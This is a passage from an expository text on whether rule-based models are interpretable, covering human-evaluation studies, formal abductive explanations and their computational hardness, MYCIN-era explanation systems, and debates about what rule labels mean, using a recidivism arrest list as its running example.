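None of this shows whether people understand the models, and researchers seldom test that. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, a review at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The reviewers read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the whole collection, had tested the method on people.

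The other 109 papers used such a phrase without running a test. In some cases the researchers said their method was explainable by design and so didn't need one, reasoning that Doshi-Velez and Kim had already criticised. Suh and colleagues object that an explanation is like a signal, and that somebody has to confirm that the receiver got it and understood it.

The 0.7% figure is best taken as a minimum. The search phrases did not include "user study", so the initial search would have missed a paper whose abstract used only that term. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated its method with users, nearly thirty times the 0.7% share. Papers from leading conferences may well include more testing than average, and the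 true share probably lies between the two. Even at one in five, most claims of this kind would have no experiment to support them.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Others asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously flawed alternative.

### Which rules people find convincing

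The better experiments on rules are mostly older, and they don't all measure the same thing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility, which researchers often conflate, and its experiments deal with plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

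They showed crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada pairs of learned rules, usually a short and a long one that applied to about the same number of cases. Their algorithms had learned, for instance, that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous, which held for 2,160 mushrooms in the data without exception. Another rule used five conditions, among them a white veil and closely spaced gills, and held for 2,192. Participants rated which rule of a pair seemed more plausible on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. They had to pass a quiz first, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who answered too fast. Altogether 390 people took part in five experiments. The first gave these results:

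| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive value here means that people tended to prefer the longer rule. They did for mushrooms and cities, but length made no detectable difference for the other two subjects.

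A second experiment tested whether people might prefer longer rules because they misread "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, not just the people in both. A participant who reads "and" this way will think an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues added quiz questions in which one of the rules had conditions that could not all be true at once. Among the people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) and shrank to τ = 0.28 for mushrooms.

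The quiz results may be more worrying. With the added questions, the share of workers who failed rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities, even though the platform had already rated these workers as highly accurate. The questions were somewhat artificial, since a rule with contradictory conditions never applies and so is never wrong. Still, every rule with two conditions depends on "and", and a fair number of ordinary readers don't seem to reliably understand the word to mean that both conditions must hold.

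In the third experiment, on film ratings, some participants also learned how well each rule had done. For example, one rule applied to 995 films and predicted 518 of them correctly (52%), while its rival applied to 55 and predicted 29 correctly (53%). Participants tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but their preferences were not significantly related to the number of films (τ = −0.08), although a percentage from 55 films is much less reliable than one from 995. The printed arrest list gives neither figure for its rules, so a judge who reads it has even less information than these participants had.

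People's knowledge of a subject affects how large a model they prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students judged larger models more comprehensible for data about labour, which they could be expected to know something about. The students preferred smaller models for data about contact lenses, which most of them knew little about. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a method that displayed a weight for every attribute.

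This is partly because a rule can identify something without describing it fully. "If it has a trunk, it's an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but it leaves out that elephants are large, grey and heavy. Algorithms that penalise length favour rules like this, because a condition that doesn't help to separate the cases only adds length. A doctor who expects a full picture of a disease may find such a rule correct but unconvincing. This shows that shortness alone won't make people accept rules, not that short rules are harder to understand. Acceptance is also a bad measure of understanding, since some of the participants who liked the long rules had misread them.

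### Speed and correct use

People do better with shorter models when they have to use them. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve with decision tables, binary decision trees and two kinds of rules, and measured their accuracy, speed and confidence. As Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise the results, larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers, though the effect was weaker in parts of the study. They add that Huysmans and colleagues didn't report whether participants knew the subject matter. In a later experiment, Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship of the same kind for decision trees.

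Huysmans and colleagues' main result was that decision tables did significantly better than trees and rules on all three measures. These tables set out the combinations of conditions in a grid, with the outcome beside each. In a vote afterwards, users also named them the easiest to work with. A table can hold exactly the same decisions as a set of rules, so the advantage came from the layout. A model's interpretability therefore depends on how it is presented as well as on how simple its logic is.

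Whether the rules are ordered also matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues report the argument by Lakkaraju and her co-authors that decision sets are more interpretable than decision lists, because a reader can understand each rule on its own. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec tested this in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016) by giving some participants a decision set and others a decision list. Participants with the set described what the model had learned more accurately and faster. The comparison doesn't show what a reader should do when two rules in a set conflict.

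Counting rules and conditions also misses differences between kinds of complexity. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people rules as explanations and asked them to work out the system's answer, check an answer the researchers supplied, and say whether that answer would still be correct if the input changed. In all three tasks, new concepts that readers had to learn affected performance more than repeated variables did. Suppose the arrest list defined "young repeat offender" as a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and used that term in the second rule. The rule would look shorter, but this result suggests that readers might take longer to work through it.

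All these experiments support a limited version of Rudin's claim. People work faster and more accurately with smaller models, as she supposes. But the number of conditions is only a rough guide to how hard a model is to use, and people did best with a format other than ordinary if-then text.

### Noticing mistakes

Rudin's strongest practical argument is that people can find errors in models they can read. People's ability to use a model quickly and correctly does not establish this, because they can also apply a bad rule quickly and correctly.

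Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested it more directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The experiments varied how many features the model used and whether people saw its inner workings or only its output, but kept its predictions the same. As expected, people who could see inside a model with few features were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who saw only the output. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

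These were linear models, not rules, and the participants judged one apartment at a time in an online task. The engineers in Rudin's story had years of experience with the grid and were criticising the model as a whole, with someone on hand who could change it. Readability may help experts repair a model over several weeks and still distract a busy person with one case to decide, such as a judge with an arrest list. Experts are not a perfect safeguard either, since Suh and colleagues cite evidence that they can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand methods they helped to design. A fairer test of Rudin's claim would give two groups of experts the same faulty data, one with a short rule list and the other with a black box, and count the faults each group finds.

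## Whether the reason for a decision can be read off the rules

Rudin says interpretable models provide their own explanations. For a rule list, this seems to mean that the reason for a decision is the rule that applied. A group of researchers in automated reasoning, including Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and Yacine Izza, disagree. They argue that the rule may include conditions the decision did not need, or omit conditions it did need. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that people still need explanations of such models, and that a good explanation contains nothing unnecessary. Their objection concerns what the rules logically imply, so it holds however carefully people read them.

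### Facts that guarantee a decision

The objection needs an exact notion of a reason. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that contains no fact it could do without. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, define it as follows. Take a case v, in which feature i has the value vᵢ, and let c be the model's decision κ(v). A set S of features is an abductive explanation if

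for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c,

and if no smaller set contained in S has the same property. A set that meets the first requirement, but perhaps not the second, is a weak abductive explanation. The full description of a case is always a weak one. The second requirement does not make S the shortest explanation available. One case can have an explanation with two features and another with five, as long as nobody can drop a feature from either.

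The arrest list from Broward County predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and for anyone with more than three priors. A 30-year-old man with five priors meets the last condition. The list would still predict arrest whatever his age or sex, so his priors alone are an abductive explanation.

The list predicts "no arrest" for a woman of 30 with no priors. Her clean record guarantees this prediction when combined with either her age or her sex, but not on its own, because a man of 19 with a clean record gets "arrest". These two combinations are her abductive explanations. Neither appears in the line that decided her case, which is only "else, predict no arrest". To find them, a reader has to go back up the list and look for a fact that blocks each rule. Having no priors blocks the second and third rules, and either her age or her sex blocks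 the first.

| Case | Prediction | Line that decides | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 30, five priors | Arrest | Rule 3 | priors |
| Man of 19, five priors | Arrest | Rule 1 | age and sex; or priors |
| Woman of 30, no priors | No arrest | Default | priors and age; or priors and sex |
| Woman of 19, no priors | No arrest | Default | priors and sex |

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature necessary if it is in every abductive explanation of a case and irrelevant if it is in none. Sex is irrelevant to the prediction for the 30-year-old man but necessary to the prediction for the 19-year-old woman, who would get "arrest" if she were a man. Someone checking the list for sex discrimination would want to know this, but the default line does not mention sex.

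The three rules that predict arrest explain their predictions better. Whenever one of them applies, the features it names are an abductive explanation, though not always the only one. The 19-year-old man with five priors falls under the first rule, which names his age and sex. But his priors alone would also have led to a prediction of arrest, so successfully disputing his age would not change the prediction.

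### Superfluous conditions in decision trees

The obvious explanation for a decision tree's decision is the path, all the answers that led to the leaf. Those answers always guarantee the decision, but some of them may be unnecessary. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has both a job and a deposit, or both a house and a guarantor. (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use the same logical pattern with unnamed features.) A tree for this policy might start with the job. An applicant with a job, no deposit, a house and a guarantor then goes through four questions, although her house and guarantor are enough to get the loan. The job and deposit questions are on her path because they matter for other applicants.

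A path can contain any number of superfluous conditions. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with at least one of 20 faults in their credit file. Any tree for this policy has a path on which 19 faults are absent and the last one checked is present. That last fault alone guarantees the refusal, so the other 19 conditions on the path are superfluous. With 100 faults, 99 would be. Changing the order of the questions does not help, because some fault has to come last.

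Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that even the smallest tree for a function can have arbitrarily large redundancy, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without any. They also report redundant paths in trees from textbooks and from algorithms that guarantee an optimal result. They worry that in medicine an unneeded condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. One tree that Marques-Silva analyses came from an algorithm that balances errors against tree size but doesn't aim to limit each path to the conditions its decision needs. Six of the tree's eight paths contain superfluous conditions, and on one path two of the five features are enough to determine the decision.

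### Conditions missing from a rule

Decision lists can have the opposite fault, where the rule that applies leaves out part of the reason for the prediction. Suppose the arrest list had another line, "if the person is over 40, predict no arrest", just above the rule for more than three priors. The man of 30 with five priors would still get "arrest" from the rule that mentions only priors. But a man of 45 with five priors would get "no arrest", so five priors would no longer guarantee the prediction. The explanation for the man of 30 would now be both his priors and his age, and a reader would have to find the age condition in a rule that did not apply to him.

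Marques-Silva gives an example with both faults. In a rule list with six yes-no features, the second rule applies to a certain case and uses features 2, 4 and 6. Those three do not guarantee the outcome, because the first rule would apply instead if features 1 and 3 both had different values. Features 3, 4 and 6 do guarantee it. Feature 3 keeps the first rule from applying, and if a change in feature 2 kept the second from applying, a later rule would give the same result. Someone who quoted the second rule as the reason would therefore include feature 2, which this explanation doesn't need, and omit feature 3, which it does.

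A reader can always get a correct reason by adding that every earlier rule failed, but in a long list most of those extra conditions are probably unnecessary. Finding which ones are necessary can be a hard problem.

### How hard it is to find an explanation

For a decision tree, an abductive explanation is easy to find. The procedure starts with all the features of the case and tries removing each one in turn. After each removal, it crosses out the branches that conflict with the remaining features and checks the leaves that are left. If they all have the same outcome, the feature was superfluous and stays out; otherwise, it goes back in. After one pass, the features that remain form an abductive explanation. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, use this procedure to prove that finding such an explanation takes only polynomial time, which means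 that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

For decision lists, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no polynomial-time method for finding the reason for a decision exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Their proof uses the problem of checking whether a given set of facts guarantees an outcome. The same conclusion follows more simply from the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem. The task there is to decide whether any combination of facts meets every requirement in a collection. Each requirement has the form "at least one of these statements must be true", and the statements can be negative.

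Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show how to turn such a collection of requirements into a decision list. Each requirement becomes a rule that gives "no" to every case that violates it, and the list ends with the default "yes". A case gets "yes" only if it meets every requirement, so finding out whether any case can get "yes" means solving the satisfiability problem.

An abductive explanation for any case that gets "no" shows whether the list gives "no" to every case. If it does, no facts are needed to guarantee that outcome, and the only abductive explanation is the empty set. If the explanation contains any feature, some case gets "yes". A fast way to find one abductive explanation would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. Ordyniak and colleagues base many of their proofs on the same connection between explaining a decision and knowing whether a model treats every case alike.

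Explanations for decision lists are hard to find, even though people can rewrite a list as a tree and explanations for trees are easy to find. The tree may be vastly larger than the list, and the easy method has to go through all of it. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that the problem is also hard for decision sets, whose rules are unordered, and Ordyniak and colleagues show that it stays hard when each rule has at most a small, fixed number of conditions.

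Ordyniak and colleagues do find a way out when there are few rules. In that case the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that a method exists whose running time is at most

f(k) × nᶜ,

where k is the number of rules, n is the size of the input and c is a constant. The function f may grow extremely fast, so the result does not promise a quick answer for 50 rules. It does mean that with few rules, extra features add only moderately to the work. For anyone who wants explainable lists, limiting the number of rules is therefore a better safeguard than limiting the length of each rule.

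They also study contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed. For lists with yes-no features, finding the smallest such set takes time proportional to aᵏ × (size of the list)², where a is the number of conditions in the longest rule and k is now the largest number of features that may change. If the longest rule has two conditions and at most three features may change, aᵏ is only 8.

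| Task | Decision trees | Decision lists and sets |
|---|---|---|
| Find one abductive explanation | Polynomial time | Hard, but tractable with few rules |
| Find the shortest abductive explanation | Hard, but tractable for small trees | Hard, but tractable with few rules |
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial time | Hard, but tractable with few rules, or with short rules and small changes |

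### When a rule is its own explanation

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives two conditions under which people can read an explanation straight off a rule in a decision set, without a search. The first is that the set has no negative overlap, meaning that no case can meet the conditions of two rules with different outcomes. The features in the rule that applied are then enough to guarantee the decision. The second is that the rule has no redundant condition. If both hold, the features in the rule are an abductive explanation.

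To check these conditions, Siala and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that either finds a solution to a satisfiability problem or proves that none exists. Let Lᵢ stand for the conditions of rule i and B for background knowledge about which cases are possible, for example that no unemployed person has a salary above 50,000. Two rules i and j overlap exactly when some case satisfies

B and Lᵢ and Lⱼ.

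If the solver finds such a case and the two rules have different outcomes, the overlap is negative.

A condition is locally redundant if the rest of the rule implies it, as "more than three priors" implies "more than one prior". It is globally redundant if removing it would extend the rule only to cases that other rules with the same outcome cover. To test for global redundancy, the solver looks for a case that violates the condition, meets the rest of the rule and falls under none of those other rules. If there is no such case, the condition is globally redundant.

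The arrest list contains an example of global redundancy. The second rule covers people aged 21 to 23 with "two or three" priors. Without the upper limit, it would also cover people of that age with more than three priors, but the third rule already predicts arrest for them. "Two or more" would therefore give the same predictions. The explanation for a 22-year-old man with two priors would still consist of his age and priors, but the new wording would not suggest that a fourth prior might take him out of the "arrest" group.

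All three rules in the arrest list predict arrest, so the list has no negative overlap and its rules can serve as reasons. But Siala and colleagues' conditions help only when a rule decides the case. When the default decides, no rule gives the reason, and every prediction of "no arrest" in this list comes from the default.

Siala and colleagues then tested models from existing software, mostly on public datasets, and allowed an hour to analyze each model. They left out decision lists because they are difficult to explain. For trees, they compared scikit-learn, a widely used library that builds trees greedily, with software from Interpretable AI (IAI) that learns optimal trees. Classification trees predict a category, and regression trees predict a number. The percentages in the table are the average share of redundant conditions in the trees that had any.

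| Trees | Fully analysed | With locally redundant conditions | With globally redundant conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification | 175 | 123 (7%) | 175 (33%) |
| IAI, classification | 177 | 82 (3%) | 135 (10%) |
| scikit-learn, regression | 20 | 20 (18%) | 0 |
| IAI, regression | 28 | 25 (15%) | 2 (about 0%) |

Every scikit-learn classification tree that Siala and colleagues finished analysing had globally redundant conditions, which made up a third of all conditions on average. The optimal trees had less redundancy but still had some. They were also smaller, averaging 17 paths rather than 35, which may explain part of the difference. Regression trees have almost no global redundancy because two leaves rarely predict exactly the same number. Their local redundancy is fairly harmless because a reader can see at once that "income above 20,000" adds nothing to "income above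 30,000".

The decision sets had few redundant conditions but a lot of negative overlap. In the sets that Siala and colleagues learned with Orange, a data-mining toolkit, an average of about 50% of the pairs of rules with different outcomes could apply to the same case. When a case meets the conditions of both a "yes" rule and a "no" rule, some further procedure has to settle the outcome, so neither rule guarantees it.

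The figure of 50% may overstate how often this happens to real people. The background knowledge in the experiments excluded only contradictions within a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. Two rules therefore count as overlapping even if the only cases that meet both never occur, such as a child with a mortgage.

Short rules are also more likely to overlap. Two rules overlap unless their conditions conflict, and rules about different features usually don't conflict. For example, "if under 25, predict arrest" and "if no priors, predict no arrest" both apply to a young person with no record. Orange's rules averaged about two conditions each. A short rule is easy to read, but it can therefore be a less reliable reason for a decision, unless all the rules share one outcome, as in the arrest list.

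In sets from Boomer, another rule-learning library, 99% of such pairs overlapped. Siala and colleagues say this is expected because Boomer uses boosting, which combines many rules to make one accurate prediction. The sets contained 49 different outcomes on average, although Boomer was predicting a single label. This suggests that many of the outcomes were numerical scores and that two rules could count as conflicting while favouring the same answer. The result shows that nobody should quote one Boomer rule as the reason for a decision, but it is weak evidence about rules that people intend to read one at a time.

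### How much this counts against short lists

The hardness results describe the worst case, so they have little bearing on a list of five rules. The arrest list has three features, so there are only eight sets of features to test, which anyone can do on paper. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) himself warns against assuming that problems that are hard in theory must be hard in practice. He mentions the simplex algorithm, a method for linear optimisation whose running time can grow exponentially but hardly ever does.

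Experiments on longer lists support him. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva learned 360 decision lists, with between 6 and 2,055 rules, and used a SAT solver on a laptop to look for every abductive explanation of every case in the data. The program finished all 360 lists within the limit of 30 minutes each. They also considered algorithms that produce very short lists, such as CORELS, but excluded them because they accept only yes-no data and because lists with a couple of rules were of no interest for the study. Their experiments are therefore no evidence that people need software to explain the kind of list Rudin recommends.

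If people need a solver to find the reason for a decision in a list of 2,055 rules, they cannot read the reason off the rules. The solver's explanation is still better than a post hoc explanation that imitates the model, because the solver works from the rules themselves and its answer is provably correct. Marques-Silva reports a test of Anchors, a popular method that gives an if-then rule as the reason for a single decision by any model. On COMPAS data, 84.4% of its explanations for a boosted-tree model failed to guarantee the decision, compared with only 3.0% on loan data. The test counted every combination of features as possible, and Marques-Silva says that later work with background knowledge gave less negative results on average. His objection to reading reasons off rules therefore does not support using black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

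Defenders of trees can also say that a redundant explanation is still correct. Marques-Silva accepts this, but replies that if redundancy did not matter, people could explain every decision by listing all the features. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks redundancy never matters, but a path with three conditions, one of them superfluous, is much more useful than a list of 130 features. Redundancy does harm when it suggests a false remedy, as it did for the loan applicant whose explanation included her age along with the real reason. The defence also does not cover decision lists with mixed outcomes, where a rule's stated conditions may not be enough to guarantee the decision.

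Minimality is also only one criterion for a good explanation. Izza and colleagues choose to equate interpretability with succinct explanations, and their conclusion that decision trees are not interpretable depends on that choice. Minimal explanations are not always short, either. In Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments, the average length for a dataset ranged from 1 to 15.8 facts, and the upper end is far more than the seven or so things Rudin thinks people can handle at once.

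An abductive explanation in its basic form also gives less information than the rule it came from. The man of 30 learns from it that having five priors guarantees the prediction. He can see from the rule that any number above three does, so one fewer would make no difference but two fewer would. More general definitions allow ranges instead of exact values, which brings the explanation closer to the wording of the rule.

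People may instead want a contrastive explanation. For the woman of 30 with no priors, one contrastive explanation is her number of priors, since enough of them would change the prediction to "arrest". Another is her age and sex together, since a man of 19 with her record would get "arrest". Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use the general result that each contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that shares at least one with every abductive explanation, and vice versa. Someone who has all the explanations of one kind can therefore work out all those of the other. For a defendant with a prediction of "arrest", the contrastive kind is probably more useful, because it identifies the facts that would have to be wrong for the prediction to change.

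## What the words in a rule mean, and what rules leave out

Even a provably correct explanation uses the same terms as the rules. If a solver shows that five priors guarantee a prediction of "arrest", the defendant still doesn't know what counts as a prior or why priors should matter. This is a separate objection to calling rules interpretable, and it applies even when a person can follow every step. The builders of expert systems encountered this problem around 1980, when they tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching.

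### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, treated their conditions as further goals, and asked the doctor when it needed a fact about the patient. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program recorded this in a "history tree". Each entry held a goal, the rules tried for it, and the condition that stopped any rule that failed.

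Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type WHY. The program then looked one level up in the tree, found the rule that needed the fact, and printed it in English, separating the conditions it had already established from those still open. A second WHY moved up another level. HOW moved down the tree and listed the rules used to establish a fact.

In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed rule 037. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught it in hospital, the rule gave strong evidence (0.8) that it belonged to a group called the enterobacteriaceae. The number is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. A second WHY showed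 that rule 003 required the group in order to identify the organism. When the doctor used HOW to ask how the program had established the point about oxygen, it cited rule 027. For the gram stain, it cited the doctor's answer to question 11.

MYCIN generated the English from templates. The rules used about 60 standard components, and each component had a sentence pattern with blanks to fill, so MYCIN could translate even a new rule without any stored text about it. This is the kind of explanation Rudin wants, because it comes from the model itself and can't diverge from it. But Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, notes that the answers to WHY and HOW left out the ordinary program code that produced the lists of recommended drugs.

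### The alcoholic rule, clause by clause

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) describes the use of MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. Clancey had expected to rely on the explanation facility and was surprised by how little it could do for a student. WHY always meant "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?" The facility did not explain why the rule was true, or why the program took up one question before another.

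Clancey names three kinds of knowledge that were missing. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to investigate next, structure is the classification of diseases and findings that such a plan relies on, and support is the medical reason for believing a rule. One of his examples is a rule about alcoholic patients, which has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The only evidence is circumstantial.
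3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

Conditions 1 and 3 look like medical facts, but they also make MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis, and then whether it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria. A doctor would recognise this as working from the general to the specific. MYCIN has no record of this plan, or even of the fact that diplococcus is a bacterium.

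Condition 2 excludes patients with laboratory evidence. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* explains that a companion rule covers those patients and gives their alcoholism less weight, because circumstantial evidence counts for less once there are physical observations. The experts had built this principle into 40 pairs of rules without stating it anywhere.

Condition 4 is there to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It has nothing to do with bacteria, but it looks just like the other conditions, so a reader could easily take it to mean that adults are more prone to this infection. The redundancy test that Siala and colleagues use wouldn't reveal its purpose either. Given the background fact that only adults are alcoholics, condition 5 implies condition 4, so the test would mark condition 4 as redundant. Deleting it would leave every conclusion unchanged, but MYCIN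 would start asking whether children are alcoholics.

Only condition 5 gives medical evidence for these bacteria, and the rule doesn't explain the connection. According to Clancey, alcoholics tend to breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, where diplococcus normally lives. The bacteria reach the lungs, and the blood carries them from there to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's defences.

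The missing reason matters most when a rule should be broken. Another MYCIN rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this is the reason can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child, but nothing in the rule shows that its purpose is partly cosmetic.

But it may be unfair to expect a rule to contain its own reason. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, so a bare rule may be an accurate record of how experts think. Explanations also have no natural end. The explanation for the tetracycline rule could continue down to the theory of chemical bonds, but in practice it stops at something the listener already accepts, such as that people don't want black teeth.

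This problem is worse for learned rules. The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules existed in medicine, and someone could find them, but a rule that CORELS learns from data may have no reason behind it.

### Two attempts to put the reasons back

Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as NEOMYCIN, which kept the different kinds separate. It had a classification of diseases, rules about causes, and "screening" rules for facts like the one about children and alcohol. Its strategy was written as meta-rules, which specify what to do next without mentioning any particular disease. Under one meta-rule, if two possible diagnoses differed in how the disease develops, the program asked a question that would distinguish them.

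In a sample case, NEOMYCIN had to determine whether the patient had leukaemia. Its first question was whether the patient's defences were compromised in any way, because a "no" would have ruled out leukaemia and several other conditions at once. Clancey and Letsinger say that experts question patients in this way, and the program represented the tactic explicitly.

The separation had limits. The order of the meta-rules favoured some lines of inquiry over others, and Clancey admits that this preference was again implicit. He also says that none of the expert systems he compared, including NEOMYCIN, used the underlying medical justifications in its reasoning.

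*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) addresses those justifications. It compares an expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. Its example is a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The old version could translate its code into English, so it would report that it had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, but it couldn't explain why high calcium called for a smaller dose.

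Swartout's solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the adviser and record how it did so. XPLAIN's domain model held causal facts, for instance that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Its domain principles were general methods, such as "if a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangers, reduce the dose". XPLAIN matched this principle against the facts to derive a specific step, reducing digitalis when potassium is low. A doctor who asked why the adviser needed the potassium level then got the causal explanation as well as the step.

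The exercise also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema didn't fit the new principle, so Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that it slows the removal of the drug from the body. The old program could print its steps for myxedema in plain English, but that hadn't revealed the mistake. This is only one case, reported by the system's own designer, but it suggests that having to state reasons can reveal errors that people miss when they read the steps.

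In informal trials of the old adviser in 1979, medical students and fellows asked how it did its calculations and why it made its recommendations, and also what its questions meant. One had a patient whose kidneys worked badly but were not getting worse, and didn't know how to answer "Is the renal function stable?" Swartout had to explain that "stable" covered this patient. XPLAIN made no attempt to handle this kind of confusion, since that would have required a model of how the user's understanding of a word differed from the program's usage.

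### Whether labels do any work

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, builds a general argument on this gap between words and what they stand for. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he considers a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the words, so replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would make the model look far less interpretable without changing what it computes.

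Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, as when researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees. If a logical model has a variable labelled "tree", somebody still has to check that it tracks trees. The label can make people think this has already been done, a problem neural networks avoid because they have no such labels. Wentworth claims that we are no better at making these connections for logical models than for neural networks.

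A reader's reply on the same page accepts the point about labels but finds the title too strong. The reader argues that a model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one with 5,000, though a model with a trillion is no easier to interpret than one with a quadrillion.

MYCIN is evidence for Wentworth's side. Clancey reports that the experts gradually stretched the term "significance" to cover both signs of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. The program still gave good advice, because its performance depended on which rules used the term, not on whether the term had a single meaning. A reader could follow every step of those rules and still misunderstand them.

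If we replaced "age", "sex" and "priors" in the arrest list with random strings, the list would still be simulatable but no longer decomposable, so it passes part of Wentworth's test.

Even with the labels restored, "prior offences" needs interpreting. The number in the data counts recorded events, so it leaves out unreported offences, and two men who have done the same things can have different counts if the police watched one of them more closely. The label also leaves unclear whether a dropped charge counts. The word "arrest" needs interpreting too, since in these data it means a new criminal charge. If officials changed how they counted priors, some predictions would change even though the wording of the list stayed the same.

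Defenders of rules can reply that somebody defined this input before the model existed. There is usually a form, a written definition or a clerk to consult. A neuron has no such definition. Researchers have to infer what it represents from what it responds to, and it may respond differently to inputs they haven't tried. (The same doubt hangs over the directions inside a network that researchers use for steering.)

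This reply seems right for a model like the arrest list, whose conditions all concern recorded facts. The label has no effect inside the model, as Wentworth says, but the definition behind it determines which number goes in, and people can check that. His argument is stronger against models with intermediate variables that nobody measures, like MYCIN's "significance". The reply holds only if the documentation exists and people read it. Even from good documentation, a judge would learn only what the count includes, and might still mistake a record of police activity for a record of behaviour.

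### Fuzzy rules and the meaning of "high"

Some rules use words with no definite boundary. In a fuzzy rule, a condition can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) gives an example from the textile industry, where an expert wrote eight rules for dyeing polyester. One says that if the temperature is high and the dye concentration is high, the colour yield is very high. Another says that if the temperature is medium and the concentration is high, the yield is high.

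Suppose the temperature is "high" to degree 0.7 and "medium" to degree 0.3, and the concentration is "high" to degree 0.6. If the system multiplies the degrees to represent "and", the rule for high temperature applies with strength 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the rule for medium temperature applies with strength 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The system may then follow the stronger rule or blend the two.

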